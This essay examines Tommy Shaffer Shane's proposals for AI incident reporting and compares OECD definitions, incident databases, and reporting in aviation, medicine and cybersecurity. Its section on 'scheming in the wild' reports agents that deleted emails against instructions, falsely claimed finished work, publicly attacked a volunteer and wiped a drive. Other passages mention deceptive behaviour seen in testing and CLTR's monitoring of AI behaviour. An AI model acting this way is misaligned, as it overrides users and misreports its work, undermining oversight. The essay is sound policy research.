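# Tommy Shaffer Shane's case for AI incident reporting, compared with EU, US and OECD approaches

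## Tommy Shaffer Shane's proposal and his argument for it

Incident reporting is the organised collection of reports about failures and misuse, so that someone can respond to them and learn from them. For example, if shops and hospitals have to report kettles with loose handles to one office, the office may find thirty from the same factory and get the kettle off the shelves. A single household could not have done this, because a family whose child was scalded would see only its own bad luck. Tommy Shaffer Shane, a policy researcher in London, wants governments to set up something similar for artificial intelligence (AI), and has been arguing for it since 2024, mostly to the British government.

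Shaffer Shane used to work at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of AI policy. He led a team there with a £10 million programme to develop AI tools for analysing disinformation, according to *Tommy Shaffer Shane*, a biographical page from the Washington think tank CNAS. He also assessed the risks to public knowledge from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He then moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks. His doctoral research at King's College London is on AI incidents.

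### The 2024 paper

According to Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety*, CLTR published his paper in June 2024, shortly before a general election, hoping that the next government would act on it. Britain had no general AI law. Each existing regulator was to deal with AI in its own field, which ministers called a context-based approach. For example, the medicines regulator would cover AI in hospitals and the financial regulator would cover AI in banks.

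In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane starts from AI's history of failing in ways nobody anticipated. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014, and he expected them to grow in number and scale as society came to depend more on AI. Authorities in aviation and medicine collect and investigate such incidents, and he believes a well-run system would give regulators equally fast insight into how AI goes wrong. He argues that DSIT should build a reporting system because it had no central, up-to-date picture of AI failures and had to find out about new harms from the news.

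He named three uses for the reports. First, regulators would see how AI fails in real settings and could correct the rules or the way organisations deploy the systems. This matters a good deal under a context-based approach, because a government that does not check models before release has to learn from what happens afterwards. Second, officials could coordinate the response to a serious incident and then look for its root cause, so that other sectors could learn from it. A hospital may be using a model with the same fault as one used by a bank, for example. Third, small failures could give early warning of large ones. For that purpose he wanted the information to reach the AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced models, and the Central AI Risk Function, a government team that assesses such risks.

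Shaffer Shane's 10,000 incidents come from news outlets, which slightly weakens his case for incident reporting because the news evidently catches a good deal already. But its coverage is uneven. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* mentions, among the cases then on record, a government algorithm that wrongly flagged about 200,000 people for possible benefit fraud. Officials had presumably closed those people's cases one at a time before anyone outside added them up. Public databases did not fill the gaps. According to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they relied mainly on reports from citizens, volunteers to enter the data and irregular donations.

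Reports have the greatest advantage when only the developer, the organisation that builds the model, can see the event. If its staff notice a user seeking help with a biological weapon and close the account, no journalist is likely to hear of it. The advantage is smaller when the victim's family knows more than the company. Shaffer Shane gives the example of a Belgian man who ended his life in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to. The case became public because his widow spoke to a newspaper. Requiring the chatbot's maker to report incidents might not have produced a report unless somebody there was reading the conversations.

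### What the UK already collected

Several reporting duties in Britain already covered some AI failures in 2024, so the claim that the country had a gap needs some care. Makers of medical devices had to tell the medicines regulator about serious incidents with their products, and some diagnostic software counts as a device. Organisations usually had 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office about a personal data breach, whether a hacker or a chatbot caused it. The Network and Information Systems Regulations required operators of essential services such as electricity to report any incident that significantly affected the continuity of the service, which would include a blackout caused by an AI system.

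In February 2024, UK ministers announced a central function with a new team to assess and monitor AI risks across sectors, in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Shaffer Shane complained that no system brought incidents to this team as they emerged. He acknowledged that some regulators would collect some reports, but concluded that these were unlikely to capture the novel harms of frontier AI.

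The four kinds of incident that he thought DSIT would miss show why. The first involves highly capable foundation models, the general models on which other companies build their products. These might discriminate, or act as misaligned agents, carrying out tasks in pursuit of goals their users never intended. Such a model can do harm without leaking data, breaking a medical device or cutting off the power. Even where one of the old duties applies, it usually falls on the hospital or the utility, though the fault lies in a model that neither built.

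The government's own use of AI in public services could also improperly stop someone's benefits, contribute to a miscarriage of justice or lead to a student's exam being marked wrongly. Data protection law defines a breach as a failure of security, so a bad decision based on secure data doesn't count as one. AI can also be misused for disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons. A company may detect and block this misuse, but none of the three duties obliges it to tell the government. Finally, Shaffer Shane feared that AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people trust deeply and give a lot of personal information, could lead to abuse, manipulation, radicalisation and dangerous advice. Device rules apply to products with a medical purpose, so they don't cover a companion that its maker sells as entertainment.

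His most telling support came from the government, which accepted in the same February 2024 document that the context-based approach might miss significant risks from highly capable general-purpose systems, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's summary, *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, told a committee of the UK Parliament that AI in Britain is regulated "only incidentally and not well", with very few rules on developing, hosting or selling it. Medicine has rules, but health care stakeholders have consistently said that these do not suit AI systems that keep changing after deployment, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

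The gap was still open in 2026, when a bill to update the network security rules was before the UK Parliament. According to written evidence to Parliament, autonomous and adaptive systems fail in ways that existing incident frameworks do not adequately capture. In March, the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the bill's reporting criteria would catch such failures. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that providers would report more forms of harmful cyber incident (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That helps with failures that look like cyber incidents, but many of those on Shaffer Shane's list do not.

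### Three steps, and what outsiders made of them

For a gap this wide, his immediate remedies were modest:

1. The government should report incidents in its own use of AI in public services. He called this low-hanging fruit. It could begin with an extension of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use, to cover what happens when the tools go wrong.
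2. DSIT should commission regulators, and consult experts, to confirm where the most worrying gaps are.
3. DSIT should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. This would start with the most urgent gap and might in time collect all the reports that UK regulators receive.

None of these steps imposes a duty on AI companies. Shaffer Shane was confident that there was a gap, but his request to regulators suggests he needed help to determine its extent.

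Outside experts mostly supported the idea but disagreed about its form. In *AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole*, a trade-press article, Ivana Bartoletti of the IT company Wipro called incident reporting a key part of AI governance for both businesses and governments. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security firm Sysdig, thought AI-specific rules were unnecessary for security incidents when broad ones such as NIS2 exist. NIS2, the European Union's network security directive, does not bind Britain, which kept an older version. Morin's argument also applies only to security incidents, such as a hacked AI server, while Shaffer Shane's proposal also covers failures that involve no hacking, such as an exam-marking system that gives the wrong marks.

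Nayan Jain, head of AI at the digital studio ustwo, wanted each industry to have its own AI governance, with no central body. That seems right for faults confined to one industry. It suits foundation models badly, because the same fault can appear in a bank, a school and a benefits office, and three regulators may each treat it as an isolated case. Cybersecurity already has a similar problem. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)*, a committee heard that businesses may have to deal with as many as 14 regulators and their conflicting guidance. Ian Hulme of the Information Commissioner's Office replied that a single regulator would have to direct its resources at the worst harms. A central AI desk at DSIT would also have to choose which harms to prioritise.

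Ekaterina Almasque of the venture capital firm OpenOcean supported the proposal because investors want a stable regulatory environment. But she told Computing that AI is too different from aviation and medicine for the comparison to work. She argued that AI will enter every sector, which makes each incident harder to track, and that the paperwork could overwhelm everyone involved. This worry about volume is probably the hardest to answer, and the three steps address it only by starting small.

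The employment lawyer Will Burrows wanted whistleblowing law changed along with any new reporting regime, because a database would not fix a gap in workers' legal protection. The law protects workers from retaliation if they warn their employer that its AI endangers health and safety, but it may not protect them if they go to DSIT first. Burrows has a point, since some of the people who know most about a failure work for companies that would rather keep it quiet.

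### From learning to emergencies

By September 2025 Shaffer Shane was CLTR's director of AI policy, and his emphasis had shifted to disasters, such as an AI-assisted terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. His report that month, *Preparing for AI security incidents*, made 34 proposals by TIME's count, which CLTR hoped to see in the government's long-delayed AI bill. AI companies would have to report serious security incidents to the government. In an emergency, officials could compel them to share information and could restrict public access to their models. Regular exercises would test these measures.

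The plan borrows from Britain's approach to biological security. Whittaker sets out its four objectives in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Government should anticipate threats by securing information about frontier AI, prevent known threats in proportion to the risk, prepare by testing the response with leading AI companies, and respond with legal powers strong enough to direct those companies quickly. At the time, Britain relied heavily on the companies' voluntary commitments, which CLTR thought were fragile.

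CLTR was not asking Britain to regulate AI models themselves, as the EU does. Shaffer Shane conceded to TIME that preparedness means accepting there will be "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". He and his CLTR colleague Jess Whittlestone have also written that AI models could proliferate widely within a few years, in a passage that reappears in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. For a government that wants both economic growth and good relations with Washington, preparedness may be the only realistic place to start. But wide deployment can limit one of the plan's emergency powers. Officials can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but that order won't remove copies the public has already downloaded.

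The change of emphasis also changes what a report is for. Suppose an AI system that helps run an electricity network starts disconnecting substations. In the emergency, the operator should call within hours and reach an official who has the power to act, even if half the facts, including the cause, are still unknown. Speed matters much less when the purpose is learning. A report is then most useful weeks later, after engineers have worked out the cause, and it becomes more valuable when it can be compared with many others. Those reports should include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, which would only distract an official dealing with an emergency.

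One regime can try both to respond to incidents and to learn from them. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a three-phase regime for the United States. A company would have to make a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system. If an incident followed, the company would notify a government agency. The agency would then help change the company's security and safety procedures to reflect what was learned. Shaffer Shane had combined the two purposes in a similar way in 2024, when he wanted a coordinated response followed by an investigation.

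They can still conflict. A company that expects a report to end in an order to withdraw its product has a reason to delay reporting, or to decide that the event was not so serious. This matters much more for a near miss that only the company knows about than for a blackout, which nobody can hide. The powers in the 2025 report would therefore make reports more useful in a crisis, but might make reports of near misses rarer.

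Without such powers, though, a fast report may achieve little. *AI Security Policy*, a programme page from the nonprofit The Future Society, says "Reporting is not response" and notes that the United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. Shaffer Shane describes officials who pull levers in the middle of a disaster and find them "not really attached to anything". By September 2026 British ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

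A company that reports an incident promptly may not yet know all the relevant facts. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If both companies had been required to report to the same body, that body would have received both accounts, though not OpenAI's until OpenAI understood its own role.

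The compulsory reporting of 2025 also covers less than the system Shaffer Shane had in mind a year earlier. It applies to serious security incidents, which might include a power cut or an attempt to build a weapon. A benefit stopped by mistake probably wouldn't qualify, nor would a companion chatbot's bad advice to one lonely user. CLTR has continued to study incidents by other means. In February 2026 it presented a Loss of Control Observatory, a prototype for detecting worrying autonomous behaviour by AI systems in the real world, which Longterm Wiki's *AI* page lists among its recent work. A CLTR study of AI systems that scheme against their users came out the same year. The researchers look for such cases themselves because nobody in Britain has to report them to CLTR.

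## What counts as an AI incident

Anyone who counts AI incidents first has to decide what qualifies as one, and the definition can change the total by thousands. The best-known definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that tries to agree on common standards.

### The OECD's definitions and a rival

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on an OECD review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Most of these define incidents by harm, whether actual or potential, and the OECD does the same. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these:

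- injury or damage to someone's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws on fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property (which includes financial loss), communities or the environment

"Use" includes misuse, so a scam with a cloned voice is an incident even if the AI worked perfectly.

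A serious AI incident involves a death or a more severe form of the same harms. Disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, which is an odd condition because engineers can usually restore power. A long blackout would probably still qualify because of the deaths or losses it caused. Perset and Aranda let each country set its own threshold, as the EU and some US states have done in law.

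An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, such as when a nurse notices that a hospital's AI has recommended ten times the right dose and throws the prescription away. The OECD also counts AI-related risks in general as hazards, even if nothing has happened yet.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a flaw that lets someone trick a bank's chatbot into revealing customers' records. It can exist for years without leading to any event, so it isn't a near miss, though it could be a hazard. Reports about vulnerabilities also need different information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that security reporting traditionally treats the system's operator as the victim and collects information about the attacker, while safety reporting is about people the AI system harms.

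The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection run by a nonprofit, counts alleged harms and near harms as incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) also include events that could have caused harm. The nurse's near miss would therefore be an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but a hazard under the OECD's.

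In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) objects that "could plausibly" gives a company no clear test. For example, its staff might learn that somebody will use its model to strengthen an attack on a water treatment plant's computers, but have no water expert on call to judge whether the attack could do serious damage.

His alternative builds on the national security case that the three-phase American regime would require before deployment. In this document, the developer uses test results and other evidence to argue that its system poses no unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the document. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't meaningfully help a non-expert to attack critical infrastructure. If it finds the model coaching someone through an attack on an electricity substation, it has to report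 this, whether or not the attack cut off power.

One advantage of this approach is that the developer does much of the thinking beforehand. Ortega concedes that it also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that a government agency could review the documents. He doesn't say how strong the evidence must be before it "weakens" a claim, which brings back some of the vagueness he wanted to remove.

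### Four cases

The Belgian man's suicide in 2023 is a serious incident under the OECD's definition if the chatbot's encouragement led to it, even indirectly. That is difficult to establish, because nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. The AIID avoids this problem by accepting alleged harm. Ortega's regime would probably miss the suicide, since a national security case is unlikely to cover a lonely user's conversations.

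If a public-sector AI system wrongly stops a benefit, that also counts as an incident under the OECD definition, because the claimant loses money and possibly a legal right. One late payment is hardly serious, at least for a family with savings, but Perset and Aranda accept that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Somebody has to notice when this happens, which is a good argument for Shaffer Shane's central desk. Ortega's definition would not cover this case either.

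An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, might delete files that the owner later recovers. If the recovery took a week of work, the deletion harmed property and was therefore an incident, but if it took a minute, it looks more like a near miss. This distinction is awkward for anyone who wants to learn about agents, because the agent did the same thing in both cases and only the quality of the backups differed. Ortega would ask whether the deletion weakened a claim, perhaps that the system stays under human control.

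Deceptive behaviour seen only in testing harms nobody, so it can't be an OECD incident, but it may be a hazard if it could plausibly do harm once people rely on the model. Ortega's definition could deal with this case more easily. If a developer has claimed that a model already on the market doesn't deceive its testers, a new test showing deception weakens that claim immediately.

A narrow definition, limited to actual harm, would exclude the deceptive test result, the quickly restored files, and the user whose account a company closes because he wanted help with a biological weapon. Such events could give early warning, one of Shaffer Shane's three uses for reports. A broad definition would include them, but the total would have no clear meaning because a death and a worry would each count as one incident. People would also have to guess which harms are plausible, so a nervous company might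 report nearly everything and a relaxed one almost nothing. It is probably sensible to collect reports of both actual and potential harm and count them separately, as the OECD's two terms allow.

### From news article to label

The OECD applies its definitions in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), a public website that relies on the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024:

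1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into one event. AIM takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, going by their summaries. A larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. An "incident" with three articles becomes a hazard if two of them come out as hazards.
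4. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles, so a label depends heavily on how a journalist wrote the story. AIM gathers articles for only four days after an event, and later ones are likely to end up as a separate entry. For example, coverage of an inquest a year after a death could be counted as a second incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that the short window probably affects the counts, because follow-up stories often appear months or years later.

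Under the OECD's common reporting framework, anyone could report an incident, including people with first-hand knowledge of it, such as a developer's employee or a victim. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible items to 29, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. A report can describe the AI as a direct cause or a "contributing factor", which suits the Belgian case better than a yes or no answer on whether the AI caused the harm.

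The OECD framework makes it optional to name the AI system or the organisation that developed or deployed it. Anyone collecting the reports might therefore never find out that many incidents involved the same system or organisation. The framework doesn't oblige anyone to report, but countries that adopt it can make more of the items mandatory. In September 2025 the OECD was still developing a way for the public to submit reports to AIM, its AI incidents monitor.

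### The 10,000 incidents

Shaffer Shane's 2024 figure of over 10,000 safety incidents came from the OECD's database, according to Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse*. The examples included a deepfake of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and inaccurate pictures of Second World War soldiers generated by Google's Gemini model. Both were embarrassing, but most people hearing the term "safety incident" would not think of either.

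AIM worked differently then. The OECD's *Event Registry data* explains that a classifier estimated whether single sentences described an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot. The working definition of an incident included potential harm and even deviations from expected performance, and the definition of "AI" was broad enough to include a simple statistical formula for credit scores. In tests, 89% of the sentences the classifier flagged did describe incidents, and it found 90% of the sentences that did. A second classifier graded severity with about 76% accuracy, and one of the grades was "hazard". The 10,000 therefore very probably included things that had not happened.

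Later counts also suggest that totals depend on what qualifies as an incident. By April 2026, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. That is fewer incidents than Shaffer Shane cited nearly two years earlier, presumably because the OECD has been relabelling its old entries by the new method. The AIID had 1,460 incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose, pooled AIM with the AIID and a third database, dropped hazards and harmless events, and merged records of the same event. It used 1,901 incidents. The stricter test probably explains part of the difference from AIM's total, though the study may also have left out records for other reasons.

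None of these totals shows how often AI fails, because nobody has divided them by the number of times people used AI. If a city's car crashes double while its traffic triples, driving there has become safer. Both the use of AI and journalists' interest in it have grown greatly since 2014. Incidents recorded in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but TIME attributes part of the rise to increased media coverage.

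The OECD (2026) has tried to correct for growing news coverage of AI by measuring incidents as a share of all AI-related news events. It presented the results at an AI conference in January. The number of reported incidents is rising, but their share has stayed stable. This measure doesn't account for how much AI is used, so the rate of failure per use could have fallen a long way in the meantime, or risen in places that reporters weren't covering.

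Most of this doesn't weaken Shaffer Shane's argument, which only requires that AI fails often and in ways nobody expected. But his figure doesn't mean there were 10,000 cases of harm, and it can't show that AI is getting more dangerous.

### Searching X for scheming

By 2026 he was looking for incidents outside the news. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) criticise databases such as AIM and the AIID because news outlets prefer stories that are novel, emotional or deadly, and so tend to miss technical failures like a coding agent that ignores an order. They also argue that the databases are too slow, since a case can take days or months to enter one, while officials in an emergency may need it within hours or even minutes.

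Their alternative is the prototype of CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funded. It searches screenshots and chat links posted on X for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users don't share. Researchers had already seen scheming in experiments, but a contrived experiment may encourage it, so the observatory looks for it in ordinary use.

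Keyword searches found about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, told to keep doubtful ones, kept 183,420. "Posts that might be relevant" would describe these more accurately than "transcripts", the abstract's term. A stronger model then scored each post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence that an AI system had acted covertly, against its user's intentions, or both. An innocent mistake also had to be the less plausible explanation. The model scored 895 posts at 5 or higher. After merging duplicates and excluding experiments, the researchers had 698 scheming-related incidents.

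These incidents don't have to involve harm, so the category is broader than the OECD's. They don't have to involve concealment either, because open disobedience also counts. In some cases, agents deleted emails after the user had told them to stop, or claimed to have finished work they had never done. In the highest-scoring case, which got an 8, an agent offered code to a widely used software library and, when a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him.

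Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, often with backups, although one agent wiped a drive that held years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues admit that incompetence might explain the more damaging cases better than scheming does.

The total depends a lot on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. The scores are also matters of judgement. When two experts scored 52 test posts, their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the experts' consensus was slightly higher, at 0.77.

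Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts on the subject rose only 1.7-fold. More discussion of scheming is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But several new agents came out during those months, and if five times as many people were using agents, the same rate of misbehaviour would produce about the same rise. Users may also have become better at posting evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate changes in behaviour from changes in use and reporting.

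The researchers searched only X, whose users lean towards technology professionals, so coding agents are probably over-represented and hospitals and schools under-represented. People can fake screenshots. Many employees can't post what they see at work because it is confidential, and the researchers think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data. Only the developers have the records needed to work out the true rate, so requiring companies to report would help more than searching more of X.

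The study became news in March 2026. The OECD's AIM entry for it, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, records all 698 cases as a single AI incident, because AIM counts news events and the study was one news event. The entry lists 15 articles. The models labelled 14 of them as incidents and the other, from the news site The Cool Down, as a hazard, on the grounds that it reported no direct harm. The entry took the majority label, so the same cases could have been classified as a hazard if the articles had described them differently.

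AIM also has an entry for a warning by Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, who compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons and called for international regulation. The OECD's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* records this as a hazard, although, according to the automatic explanation, the article describes no specific event in which AI led to harm. The label has some basis in the OECD's definition, which includes AI-related risks, and Cooper was warning of large ones. As a result, AIM's count of hazards gives a minister's speech the same weight as a near miss at a power station.

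## What aviation, medicine and cybersecurity show, and who should report

Shaffer Shane argues from analogy as well as from the number of AI incidents. He reasons that reporting made other dangerous fields safer and that AI resembles them in the ways that matter, so reporting should make AI safer too. He told The Guardian, in a remark Computing repeated, that reporting had played a "transformative role" in industries such as aviation and medicine. CSET adds cybersecurity, as do Wei and Heim, and it probably offers the best evidence of the three.

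### Aviation

In October 1974, the crew of an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to that crash.

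The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, helps to fund ASRS, but the space agency NASA runs it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved sends in an account of what happened.
2. Two analysts with experience in aviation read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, they can alert whoever is able to fix it, without naming the reporter.
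3. They choose some reports for closer study and may phone the reporter with questions.
4. They remove all identifying details, destroy the original and add the studied reports to a public database.

The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days and hasn't broken the rules in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

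Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once strayed into controlled airspace because another radio call drowned out part of a message. The controller had told him to "remain clear", but he heard that he was cleared to enter. The mistake had no consequences, but he filed a report anyway. He explains in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that he did so because ASRS gave him a credible place to tell the truth.

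By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. Some of the results are small, such as Los Angeles airport's promise to repaint confusing markings larger after an alert. ASRS also contributed heavily to a bigger change, the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight.

NASA concedes that nobody can know how many crashes incident reporting has prevented. Aircraft, instruments and training have also improved since 1976, so reporting can't be the only reason flying is safer. Counting the reports doesn't measure safety either. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online reference article, warns that people often mistake the reports for valid statistics.

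Britain has a similar confidential scheme, CHIRP, which promises that no company or regulator can see its reports. A separate public body, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, investigates accidents and serious incidents. It received 783 notifications in 2025 and sorted them by importance, opening one formal investigation, 23 in the field and 56 by correspondence (AAIB, 2026). It made only nine formal recommendations that year, but the industry took 97 significant safety actions as a direct result of its investigations. These actions are stronger evidence of the investigations' effect than a falling accident rate, because each can be traced to a particular investigation, though they don't show how many lives were saved.

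Reports are also useless if nobody looks for patterns in them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. According to FlightGlobal, investigators found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time.

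NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a statement from the American accident investigators, concludes that the FAA did too little analysis and failed to act in time. The FAA had largely reviewed encounters between aircraft one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an article on the investigators' hearing. Staff feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The United States missed 15,000 warnings despite having a widely admired reporting system, and a new AI desk at DSIT could easily do the same.

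### Medicine

Reporting in medicine is extensive but patchy. Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects suspected side effects from doctors, patients and drug companies, and the United States has a similar scheme, MedWatch. Forty reports of liver failure after a new drug would give a regulator a reason to investigate, but they wouldn't prove that the drug was responsible, because some of those patients would have fallen ill anyway.

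Busy doctors report only a small share of the side effects they see. CSET concluded that because health care relied on voluntary reporting, incidents went unreported and researchers couldn't compare the data. A legal duty to report makes a large difference. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in MedWatch come from medical device manufacturers, which have to submit them. Aviation again does better than medicine, as they also cite an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

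Hospitals also collect reports about their own mistakes, but critics often say these reports go unread. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Reports of harmless incidents are still useful, but someone needs time to read them, and staff who never hear back will probably stop sending them.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity relies more on compulsory notices with short deadlines. For example, a British airport that counts as an essential service must tell the Department for Transport about a serious enough disruption within 72 hours of learning of it, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Urgent reporting*. Wei and Heim similarly suggest that companies send a quick first notice of severe AI incidents, which they can add to later.

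In cybersecurity, some evidence suggests that reporting itself made a difference. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that when American states required companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report them even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

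The likely reason is that companies took more care once they knew they would have to admit their failures. If so, this is evidence that reporting works as a deterrent. It is weaker evidence that reporting helps people learn from others' mistakes, which is how ASRS is supposed to work and what Shaffer Shane mostly wanted in 2024. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates. That makes the reports hard to combine, so cybersecurity isn't a great model for learning.

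The analogy is therefore decent evidence that reporting can help, but much weaker evidence for any claim about how much it helps. Wei and Heim examined nine industries but did not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits for AI.

### How well AI fits the comparison

A near-collision involves two aircraft at a particular time and place, but a chatbot's bad influence on someone may build up over months. Even a sudden AI failure can have several causes, such as the model, the instructions it received or the hospital's own data. However, AI agents can leave much better records than a pilot's memory. Justin Boitano of the chipmaker Nvidia told Axios (*Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026) that the software around an agent can monitor everything the agent does, like a flight recorder. Such records are useful when an agent deletes files, but less so in the case of the Belgian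 man's suicide, where the doubt isn't about what the chatbot wrote.

Volume is another difference, and Ekaterina Almasque's worry about paperwork was fair. ASRS generally receives over 10,000 reports a month, and AI incident reporting could produce many more. But ASRS copes by studying only some reports closely, and has issued roughly one alert for every 280 reports. In nuclear power and pesticides, local or national bodies handle the routine cases and pass on those that others can learn from. An AI system could also do some of the sorting, as the OECD's models already do with news articles.

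Commercial rivalry is harder to deal with. AI developers guard details of their models and training data, which are often what an investigator would need. Airlines compete too, but unions help run some of the FAA's voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions. NASA runs a similar confidential scheme for American railways, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

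Some technology companies are trying voluntary reporting anyway. In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example of what the exchange is meant to achieve. Members would confidentially report cases such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, along with certain near misses. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but supporting a draft is much easier than reporting your own embarrassing failure. A legal duty handles rivalry better, because a company loses less by reporting its failures if its competitors have to report theirs too.

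The most serious difference is probably the risk of lawsuits. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that a company's honest account of what went wrong is exactly what a claimant's lawyer would want. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and hoped that companies and governments would share incidents with it, but eight years later they mostly haven't. He points out that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, with about two thousand similar suits pending.

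The immunity that makes ASRS attractive covers the regulator's penalties against individuals, so it wouldn't solve this problem for a company. SAFE offers no formal legal protection. Legislators could stop courts from using the reports, and in a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said such protection would make them more likely to report. But victims could lose evidence. A fairer law might protect the report but let courts use the original logs, so that a family could still prove its case from the conversation.

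McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, where sharing is already normal and politically easier. He may be right about the politics, but a government that stopped there would have the same gaps as CLTR's 2025 plan.

### Who should report

No single group can see everything that goes wrong, and each has its own reasons to keep quiet.

| Who | What they can see | What deters them |
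|---|---|---|
| Developers | Misuse, failures in private tests, the same fault at several customers | Lawsuits, rivals, and orders to withdraw a model |
| Deployers, such as hospitals | What the system did on their premises and whom it affected | Liability, bad publicity, and doubt about whether the AI was at fault |
| Public bodies | Patterns across many benefit claims or exam papers | Political embarrassment |
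| Employees | Failures that their managers would rather hide | Fear of losing their job |
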